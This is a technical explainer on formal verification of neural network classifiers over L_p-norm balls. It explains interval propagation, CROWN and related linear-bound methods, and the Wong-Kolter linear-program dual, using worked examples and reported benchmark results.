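# Neural network verifiers for L_p-norm balls and their reuse after an input transformation

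## What a norm-ball verifier is asked and what it answers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, not only on those that have been tested. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can turn a confident, correct prediction into a wrong one. Engineers who want to use these networks in cars or aircraft would like a guarantee that this cannot happen.

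A guarantee needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, but nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a dog". Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. A weaker requirement, robustness, is easy to write down: the network should give the same label to a given picture and to every sufficiently similar picture. A norm-ball verifier is a program that takes "sufficiently similar" to mean "within distance epsilon" and tries to prove this requirement.

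### The question

A feed-forward classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector z, computes the affine map Wz + b with a fixed weight matrix W and bias vector b, and then applies an activation function to each entry. The standard activation in this field is ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A neuron's pre-activation is the number that enters its activation function. The last layer usually has no activation and produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Convolutional layers also fit this description, since a convolution is an affine map in which many weights are zero and many others are repeated.

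Write x0 for the given image, c for its correct class and f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x. The margin against a rival class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), which stays positive as long as c outscores j. The norm ball is the set of all x with ‖x − x0‖_p ≤ ε. The verifier's question is then:

Is the minimum of f_c(x) − f_j(x), over all x in the ball and all rivals j, greater than 0?

The same verification problem can be stated in several ways. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, pose it as a yes-or-no question and look for the largest radius at which the answer is still yes. Others maximise the rival class's lead. The file format of the field's annual competition describes only the counterexample, so a property holds when no input fits that description.

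The value of p determines how distance is measured. The L_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the L_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A robustness radius means little without the norm, because balls of equal radius can differ greatly in size from one norm to another. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L_infinity ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the farthest image in that ball is at L_2 distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original and at L_1 distance 78.4.

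### Why trying inputs does not settle it

One way to test the property is to search the ball for an input that the network misclassifies. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin and moves back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A single input with a negative margin refutes the property, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

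An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists within the radius. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small convolutional network and an image of an eight. An attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at radius 0.1 found only images that the network still classified as eights, but exhaustive search found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

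A fine grid has the same weakness. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries rotations from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps. Even if the classifier is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees, it may still misclassify the image at some angle in between. A grid proves robustness only when combined with a bound on how much the margin can change between neighbouring points.

### Why the exact answer is expensive

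In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an early exact verifier for ReLU networks and argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. They translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or", and the task is to find an assignment that satisfies every clause.

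The translation turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1. For a clause with entries r1, r2 and r3, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding these values over k clauses gives k exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. To rule out in-between inputs such as 0.3, Bollig's version of the proof adds an output ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 for each input r, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. A procedure that could always decide whether the network can reach a sum of k with all extra outputs at zero would therefore solve 3-SAT. The input region is a cube with side 1, which is an L_infinity ball of radius 0.5 around its centre.

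The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. To show that the problem is in NP, they guessed a violating input and checked it, but did not show that a violating input with a short enough description exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this by instead guessing whether each ReLU is active (passing its value through) or inactive (returning zero). Once those choices are fixed, the whole network is affine, and linear programming can check for a violating input in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns, which can reach 2^n for n ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, the problem becomes polynomial. Only unstable neurons, those whose pre-activation can take either sign over the input set, require a guess.

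Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also remains NP-hard for deep networks only four neurons wide whose input is one number between 0 and 1. So a problem with a single free parameter, such as a rotation angle, can still be hard. The paper also proves that approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bounding method must therefore be off by more than that constant on some networks.

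These worst-case results are about contrived networks. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, and found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

### Three possible answers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without doing either, so the possible answers are proved, counterexample, and unknown.

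An answer of "unknown" means that the method was too weak or too slow for this instance, and the network may still be robust there. Complete verifiers also return it, because in practice they run under a time limit. The field treats a wrong answer as much worse than "unknown", as the scoring described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

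The headline statistic, certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust over the stated set. Unknowns therefore count against it. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a weaker linear program when time ran out, and counted any image still undecided as vulnerable. The result is a lower bound on the network's true robustness, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

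Incomplete verifiers gain speed through relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle. They then minimise the margin over the larger set. This minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive result proves the property. A negative result is inconclusive because it may come from a point that no real input produces.

### Minimising an affine function over a ball

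When the margin is an affine function, a·x + b, the verification problem has an exact closed-form solution, and much of the field relies on this case. If x = x0 + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, then a·x + b = a·x0 + b + a·δ, and only the last term depends on the perturbation. Hölder's inequality gives |a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, so a·δ is never below −ε‖a‖_q.

Some δ in the ball always reaches this limit. For p = infinity, move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For p = 2, move a distance ε straight against a. For p = 1, spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest coefficient. Hence:

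minimum of a·x + b over the ball = a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖_q

Take a = (3, −4), b = 1, x0 = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3. The value at the centre is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

| Ball | Dual norm of a | Minimum | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | L_1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 | (0.7, 0.8) |
| L_2 | L_2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | (0.82, 0.74) |
| L_1 | L_infinity: 4 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | (1, 0.8) |

At the same radius, the property holds for the L_2 and L_1 balls but fails for the L_infinity ball, with (0.7, 0.8) as the counterexample.

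Real margins are not affine, so a large family of verifiers, of which CROWN is the best known, constructs an affine function that lies below the margin everywhere on the ball and applies the formula to that function. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop*, this step needs no explicit optimisation over the input set. It is also often the only step where a linear-bound verifier uses the shape of that set, whether it is bounding the final margin or an intermediate neuron's pre-activation. Changing the norm means changing q, and replacing the ball with another set means minimising an affine function over that set, which is just as easy for a box of independent intervals.

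### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe it for an L_infinity ball, with the limits stored as a vector of midpoints μ and a vector of radii r. An affine layer turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This is the dual-norm formula for p = infinity, applied to each row of W with a separate radius for each input. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the new limits. At the end, the lower limit of the correct score minus the upper limit of the rival's score is a lower bound on the margin. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

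The drawback of interval propagation is that it doesn't track how the neurons in a layer depend on one another. Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). Suppose this is the rival class's score, the correct class has a constant score of 2.5, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. The rival's score never exceeds 1, so the true minimum margin is 1.5. Interval propagation bounds the first ReLU between 0 and 2 and each of the others between 0 and 1. Its upper bound on the rival's score is therefore 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, which makes its lower bound on the margin −0.5, and the verifier returns "unknown". The rival's score could reach 3 only if x2 were −1 in the first term and +1 in the second.

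Splitting the problem at x2 = 0 fixes this. In each half, the upper limit on the rival's score falls to 2 and the margin is at least 0.5, which proves the property. Branch and bound makes such splits systematically, and verifiers built on loose bounds can use it to recover completeness. Gowal and colleagues also use an improvement that takes less computation. They subtract the two scores inside the last affine layer before bounding anything, so whatever the scores have in common cancels.

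How much the looseness matters depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks so that their interval bounds would be tight. On the MNIST handwritten digits at L_infinity radius 0.3, this lowered the verified error rate (the share of test images not certified) from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove much about a network trained without verification in mind.

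### The reuse problem

Everything so far assumes that the inputs of interest fill a ball around x0 in pixel space, but many natural changes to an image produce inputs that do not. Rotating a 28-by-28 digit by just under six degrees shifts a stroke ten pixels from the centre by a whole pixel. Where the stroke has a sharp edge, a pixel can go from black to white, which is an L_infinity distance of 1. An L_infinity ball of that radius contains every possible image, including examples of all the other digits, so no useful classifier gives the same label throughout it. Giving each pixel its own range is tighter but still admits images whose pixels correspond to different rotation angles. Mohapatra and colleagues tried such conversions for changes of hue, saturation and lightness and obtained very poor certificates. Yet the rotated images form a single curve, traced by one angle that varies over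 a few degrees. The difficulty is to make a norm-ball verifier work on that interval of angles, for instance by writing the rotation as extra layers in front of the network, while keeping its proof sound.

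## CROWN: linear bounds passed backward through the network

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN keeps much of the dependence between neurons that interval propagation loses. It bounds each neuron above and below by affine functions of the input, and computes numerical bounds from them only when they are needed for a particular neuron or margin. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm in *Certified but Private* as the basis of many state-of-the-art verification tools.

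### Two lines around a ReLU

An affine layer needs no approximation, since an affine function of an affine function is again affine. The approximation enters at the activations.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in the ball. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, a single line describes the ReLU exactly. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs two lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1

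The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this chord. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ, where 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. It lies at or below zero for negative z and at or below z for positive z, so the choice of λ affects how tight the bound is but not whether it is sound.

The lines 0 and z are both valid lower bounds, and using both would bound the ReLU more tightly than using either alone. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains why a method of this kind keeps only one. If p neurons feed the next one with positive weights and each has two lower lines, substitution produces 2^p lower bounds on that next neuron. A linear program can keep both lines without this exponential growth, but it takes much longer to solve.

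### The backward pass

Let z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ be the pre-activations of layer k, h⁽ᵏ⁾ the values after the activation, and h⁽⁰⁾ = x the input. To bound a margin from below, CROWN works from the last layer toward the input. At each stage it holds a row of coefficients A and a constant d such that, for every input in the ball,

margin ≥ A·h⁽ᵏ⁾ + d

1. Start at the last hidden layer. A is the correct class's row of the final weight matrix minus the rival's row, and d is the difference between their biases. At this point the two sides are equal.
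2. Replace each activation with one of its two lines. Where the coefficient A_i is positive, a lower bound on the neuron gives a lower bound on the margin, so take the lower line. Where A_i is negative, the inequality flips, so take the upper line. Multiply A_i by the slope of the chosen line, and add the old A_i times the line's intercept to d.
3. Substitute the affine layer: add A·b⁽ᵏ⁾ to d, then replace A with AW⁽ᵏ⁾.
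4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input x remains.
5. Apply the dual-norm formula. The lower bound on the margin is A·x0 + d − ε‖A‖_q.

An upper bound works the same way, with the two lines exchanged in step 2 and a plus sign in front of ε.

Step 2 needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and CROWN finds them by running the same procedure on each neuron in turn. The first layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact limits. CROWN uses those limits to set the lines for the first layer's ReLUs, then runs a backward pass from each neuron in the second layer, and so on up to the output.

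### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], which is an L_infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin. The true minimum is easy to find by hand. When both ReLUs are active, their sum is z1 + z2 = 2x1. When only one is active, the sum is that neuron's pre-activation. The sum is at most 2 in both cases, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the property holds.

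Interval propagation places each ReLU's output between 0 and 2, so it gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 on the margin. Reaching that value would again require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

CROWN starts with the pre-activation bounds. The coefficient vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have L_1 norm 2, so l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and both are unstable. The chord is 2(z + 2)/4 = 0.5z + 1. Both ReLUs enter the margin with coefficient −1, so the lower bound uses the chord for each:

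margin ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z1 + 1) − (0.5z2 + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5z1 − 0.5z2

The next step substitutes the first layer. Each neuron contributes −0.5 to the coefficient of x1, which makes −1. The contributions to the coefficient of x2 are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel:

margin ≥ 0.5 − x1

The dual norm of (−1, 0) is 1, so the lower bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
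| Interval propagation | −1.5 | unknown |
| CROWN | −0.5 | unknown |
| True minimum | 0.5 | the property holds |

CROWN's lower bound is 1 higher than the interval bound because x2 cancels. The chords account for the rest of the gap. At (1, 0), for example, both pre-activations equal 1, and each chord gives 1.5 where the ReLU gives 1. The lower bound is smallest there, but the network's real margin is 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample.

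CROWN does prove the property on a smaller ball. At radius ε, the interval bound is 2.5 − 4ε, the CROWN bound is 2.5 − 3ε and the true minimum is 2.5 − 2ε. Intervals certify every radius below 0.625 and CROWN every radius below 0.833, while the network is robust up to 1.25. Larger networks have no such simple formulas, because l and u change with ε, and the lines change with l and u. Zhang and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius by binary search, recomputing all the bounds at each radius.

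The choice of norm also affects the limits on the hidden neurons, which are computed before the last step. On an L_2 ball of radius 1, each pre-activation lies between −√2 and √2, the chord becomes 0.5z + 0.71, and the bound on the margin rises to about 0.09, which is enough for a proof. On an L_1 ball of radius 1, the pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum. The final coefficient vector is (−1, 0) in all three cases and its dual norm is always 1, so the whole improvement comes from tighter limits on the hidden neurons.

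### Choosing the lower line

Several groups arrived at nearly the same method in 2018 and 2019. Their methods all use the chord as the upper line for an unstable ReLU and differ mainly in the slope of the lower line.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, CROWN's immediate predecessor. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l). Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients at every layer, so one set of matrix products is enough for both.

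DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), uses the same parallel lines but carries them forward through the network. It represents every neuron as an affine expression in shared noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The set of joint values these expressions can take is a zonotope. An unstable ReLU turns z into λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and e is a new noise symbol. In the example, x1 and x2 are the first two symbols, and each ReLU becomes 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e with its own e. The margin is then 1.5 − x1 − 0.5e3 − 0.5e4, whose minimum is again −0.5. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses zonotopes and also adds one symbol per unstable ReLU.

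CROWN and DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, let the upper and lower lines have different slopes. Both choose a lower slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For l = −1 and u = 3, that area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, compared with 3 for Fast-Lin's parallel line. This choice never leaves more area than the parallel line. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) counts DeepPoly among the most widely used verifiers of its type.

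CROWN and DeepPoly use almost the same rule, but they break ties differently, and the example happens to be a tie. The lower bound on its margin uses only chords, so all four methods return −0.5. Their lower lines matter if a second layer contains a neuron with pre-activation ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), whose true minimum is 0:

| Method | Lower slope of an unstable ReLU | Slope for l = −2, u = 2 | Lower bound on ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) |
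|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | u/(u − l) | 0.5 | −1 |
| DeepZ | u/(u − l) | 0.5 | −1 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 | −2 |
| DeepPoly | 1 if u > −l, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative, yet three of the four methods would treat the new neuron as unstable and relax it needlessly. Plain interval bounds avoid this error, and a verifier can compute both interval and linear bounds and keep the tighter one. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) points out that linear bounds are provably tighter than interval bounds when the lower slope is 0, but this is not guaranteed for other slopes.

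Choosing the smallest area for each neuron does not always give the best bound on the output either. For example, the expression ReLU(z1) − 0.5z1, which can arise when a connection skips over the ReLU, equals half the absolute value of z1, so its minimum is 0. A lower line with slope 0.5 proves this exactly, while slopes 0 and 1 both give −1. The best slope for a neuron depends on the rest of the network, which is why later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN optimise the slopes for the property being verified. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that all four methods are quick, greedy ways of bounding the same kind of relaxed problem.

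Unlike the designers of the other verifiers, Singh and colleagues designed DeepZ and DeepPoly to stay sound under floating-point arithmetic, with DeepZ rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. They note that Fast-Lin does not do this, so rounding errors could in principle make it unsound.

### What the adaptive slope gained in 2018

Zhang and colleagues compared the average radius that CROWN and Fast-Lin could certify on 100 random test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. They skipped images that the network misclassified. On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, CROWN increased the average certified L_infinity radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took 16.66 seconds per image on a single processor thread, and Fast-Lin took 8.98. On a four-layer network for the MNIST digits, CROWN increased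 the radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997.

These radii are small. If pixel values span a range of length 1, then 0.00169 is less than half the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The certified radius may be far below the true one. Weng and colleagues measured this gap for Fast-Lin on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, which were small enough for the exact verifier Reluplex. With two layers, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, while the true average was 0.0777, about 2.5 times as large. With three layers, the figures were 0.0229 and 0.0682, and the gap grew to a factor of about 3.

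### What the bounds cost

Consider a network of m layers with n neurons each. A backward pass from one neuron in layer k goes through up to k weight matrices and takes about kn² operations. Repeating this for all n neurons in the layer takes about kn³ operations, and summing over the layers gives O(m²n³), the complexity Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN. Running the network once on one image takes about mn² operations, so full CROWN takes roughly as much computation as running the network once for every neuron in it.

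Most of this goes into the pre-activation bounds. Xu and colleagues describe two cheaper ways of getting them:

- **Intervals first.** Compute the hidden neurons' limits by interval propagation and run the backward pass only from the outputs. The cost is then about one network run per output, but looser limits give looser chords.
- **Linear bounds carried forward.** Express every neuron directly as two affine functions of the input, layer by layer. The cost grows with the number of inputs that can vary, which is high for an image with thousands of free pixels and low when only a few quantities change.

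Xu and colleagues suggest that the forward method could suit generative models, which turn a short input vector into an image, but they leave this to future work.

CROWN runs in polynomial time, which also makes it practical to use inside more computationally demanding systems. Zhong and colleagues combined it with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, so that a company can prove its network is robust without revealing the weights. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds.

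### Sigmoid and tanh

The backward pass also works for activations other than the ReLU, as long as each has one line above it and one below it that are valid between l and u. Zhang and colleagues give such lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the arctangent, which are all S-shaped, with a convex part for negative z and a concave part for positive z.

If l ≥ 0, the function is concave over the whole range. Any tangent lies above it, and the chord between its endpoints lies below it. If u ≤ 0, the function is convex and the two exchange places. When the range includes both signs, a chord may cross the curve, so CROWN uses tangents that pass through an endpoint. The upper line starts at the left endpoint (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which satisfies

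(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d)

The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0. The equations for d have no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If the tangent point falls outside the range, the chord is a valid bound, and CROWN uses it instead.

For tanh between −1 and 2, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has slope 0.82. The lower line touches it at about −0.77 and has slope 0.58.

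DeepPoly avoids the search. When the input range includes both signs, it draws two parallel lines, one through each endpoint of the curve, using the smaller of the curve's slopes at those endpoints. In the tanh example that slope is only 0.07, and the area between the lines is about four times as large as with CROWN's tangents. But DeepPoly's lines stay within the range of values that tanh takes between −1 and 2, while CROWN's upper line reaches 1.69 at the right end, even though tanh is always below 1.

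Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes only about 20% longer on networks with smooth activations than on ReLU networks of the same size.

### From layered networks to any computation graph

The original CROWN handles a plain stack of layers, but modern networks also have connections that skip layers, products of two computed quantities, and values that are reused in several places. For some years researchers derived new bounds by hand for each architecture. Xu and colleagues replaced these derivations with a general algorithm and an open-source library, auto_LiRPA, where LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". They compare it to automatic differentiation, which spared researchers from deriving gradients by hand.

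The library treats a network as a graph whose nodes are elementary operations. Each type of operation has one rule, which takes the coefficients on a node's output and returns coefficients on the node's inputs and a constant, so that the new expression bounds the old one. The rule for an affine operation is step 3 of the backward pass, and the rule for an activation is step 2.

The algorithm starts at the output with coefficient 1 and applies these rules backward. When a value feeds several later nodes, the algorithm adds the coefficients from all of them before continuing backward from that value. In the example network, the input x2 feeds both z1 and z2, and its coefficients −0.5 and +0.5 cancel only because the algorithm adds them before taking a minimum. Xu and colleagues prove that the result is sound for any graph without cycles, provided that each rule is sound.

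A product of two varying quantities needs a plane below it and a plane above it instead of lines. If x lies between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a valid lower plane:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

Starting from (u_x − x)(y − l_y) gives an upper plane in the same way. With rules for products, the algorithm can handle the attention layers of a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

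Any node without inputs can be perturbed, not only the pixels, and the allowed perturbations need not form a norm ball. Xu and colleagues, for instance, let a network's weights vary within an L_2 ball and bounded how far its training loss could rise. For text classifiers, they allowed up to six words in a sentence to change to synonyms. Since the final bound is affine, each word contributes to it separately, so a short dynamic program can find the worst choice of replacements in place of the dual-norm formula.

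In the synonym experiments, the benefit of linear bounds also varied with the network and its training. For an ordinarily trained Transformer with 82.0% accuracy on unmodified sentences, interval propagation certified 0.6% of the test sentences against a single replaced word, while linear bounds certified 65.0%. For an ordinarily trained LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, none of the methods tested certified even 1%. After training designed to keep the bounds tight, the certified share rose to between 76% and 78% for both networks, and linear bounds were less than one percentage point better than interval propagation.

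The bounds are differentiable, so an optimiser can adjust the network's weights to improve them. On CIFAR-10 at L_infinity radius 8/255, Xu and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network using a backward pass from the last layer and interval bounds everywhere else. Its verified error was 66.62%, compared with 69.56% for the same architecture trained with interval bounds alone.

A library of rules relaxes one elementary operation at a time, so a formula built from several products, roots or trigonometric functions accumulates error at every step, even when a single pair of planes could enclose the whole formula more tightly. Akinwande and colleagues encountered this problem when they verified networks that steer physical systems, whose equations of motion couple several variables. They computed affine bounds for each of these multivariable functions as a whole and inserted the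 result into the graph as a single node, which the backward pass treats like any other.

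## Wong and Kolter's linear program and the limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

CROWN keeps only one of the two lower lines of an unstable ReLU, while a linear program can include both as constraints. Wong and Kolter (2017) based a verifier on such a program before CROWN existed, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, and showed how to bound its optimal value without solving it. CROWN, DeepPoly and similar verifiers approximate the same program, so none of them can prove a tighter bound than its exact solution gives.

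### The triangle

Take an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, and write h for its output. The exact relation h = max(0, z) is a bent line, which is not a convex set. The program replaces it with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The points (z, h) that satisfy all three constraints fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can be tighter. Salman and colleagues trace this relaxation to a 2017 verifier by Ruediger Ehlers.

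The full program has a variable for every input, every pre-activation and every ReLU output. It minimises the margin subject to the affine layer equations, the triangle constraints for each unstable neuron, the exact relation for each stable neuron, and the condition that the input lies in the ball. Every constraint is linear for an L_infinity or L_1 ball, but with an L_2 ball the program remains convex and is no longer linear.

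Keeping both lower lines can make the bound much tighter. For ReLU(z1) − 0.5z1, CROWN and DeepPoly both return a lower bound of −1, while the triangle relaxation gives the true minimum, 0.

The difficulty is computation time. The triangles depend on l and u, and the tightest values come from solving the same kind of program for every hidden neuron. For a network with 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues estimate about 10,000 programs per image at around 10 seconds each, which adds up to more than a day.

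### A bound from any dual solution

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by working with the program's dual. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative weight and summing them gives another inequality that holds at every point the program allows. If the weights make all the hidden variables cancel, the sum is margin ≥ a·x + d. The dual-norm formula then gives the minimum of a·x + d over the input ball, which is a lower bound on the margin.

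Suppose the sum so far contains the term A_i·h_i for some unstable neuron i.

- If A_i is negative, give the chord the weight |A_i|. This replaces h_i with u(z_i − l)/(u − l).
- If A_i is positive, give h_i ≥ z_i the weight αA_i and h_i ≥ 0 the weight (1 − α)A_i. Their sum is A_i·h_i ≥ αA_i·z_i.

Both weights in the positive case are non-negative exactly when α lies between 0 and 1. So α is the slope of a lower line, and the calculation is the backward pass described for CROWN. Wong and Kolter present it as a "dual network", which runs through the transposed weight matrices much as backpropagation does.

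Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, since each step only adds valid inequalities. Stopping a solver early on the original minimisation does not guarantee a sound bound, because its value is still above the minimum and may be positive when the minimum is negative. Salman and colleagues recommend the dual partly for this reason when the program is not linear, since the optimisation can stop at any moment and still return a valid bound.

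With the best α for every neuron, the dual bound equals the linear program's optimum. Wong and Kolter fix α at the chord's slope, u/(u − l), rather than optimizing it, so their bound is numerically the same as Fast-Lin's.

### Training against the bound

A bound built from matrix products and simple formulas has gradients, so an optimiser can improve it by changing the weights. The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins m_j against the rivals j:

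loss = log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j))

The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing the margins with their lower bounds gives an upper bound on the loss of the worst input in the ball. Wong and Kolter train the network to reduce this upper bound. For a two-class network whose true minimum margin is 0.5 and whose certified bound is −0.5, the worst real loss is 0.47 and the upper bound is 0.97. Training can lower the upper bound by making the network more robust or just by making it easier to verify.

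On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network with a verified error of 5.82% at L_infinity radius 0.1. Within a year, Gowal and colleagues had reached 8.05% at three times that radius by training with plain interval bounds, so the earlier result is now mainly of historical interest.

The same bound can also detect adversarial examples among new inputs. If an attacker has changed an image's label by moving the image less than ε, the ε-ball around the altered image contains the original, which has a different label, so no sound verifier can certify that ball. Flagging every uncertified input therefore catches all such adversarial examples, but also raises some false alarms.

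### One program behind many verifiers

Salman and colleagues examined how much the shortcuts loosen the bounds. Their framework covers CROWN and its relatives as well as Wong and Kolter's method, which it treats as a greedy way of solving the program's dual. They also proved that the relaxed program and its dual have the same optimum, so solving one exactly gives no tighter a bound than solving the other.

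In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues took the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLU still in it, but its best bound is no tighter than that of the triangle relaxation. The dual handles each neuron by minimising an expression of the form μz − λh along the ReLU's graph. Because this expression is linear in z and h, it has the same minimum over the graph as over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. Salman and colleagues proved that the two optima coincide for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. They called this common optimum the convex relaxation barrier.

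The proof requires each output of a non-linear layer to depend on its own separate inputs, as in a ReLU layer. A layer that turns one rotation angle into hundreds of pixel values violates this condition. For such a layer, bounding each pixel separately does not in general give the tightest convex relaxation.

### Twenty-two CPU-years

The limit on all these methods would matter little if it were close to the true value. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues solved the linear program to optimality, including for the bounds on every hidden neuron. They split the work into around 100 million small jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years.

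The table gives their results, as shares of test images, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The attack gives a lower bound on the network's true robust error, and the triangle program and the greedy dual give upper bounds. The exact solver's result is a range where the solver reached its one-hour time limit.

| Training | L_infinity radius | Attack | Exact solver | Triangle program, solved optimally | Greedy dual |
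|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

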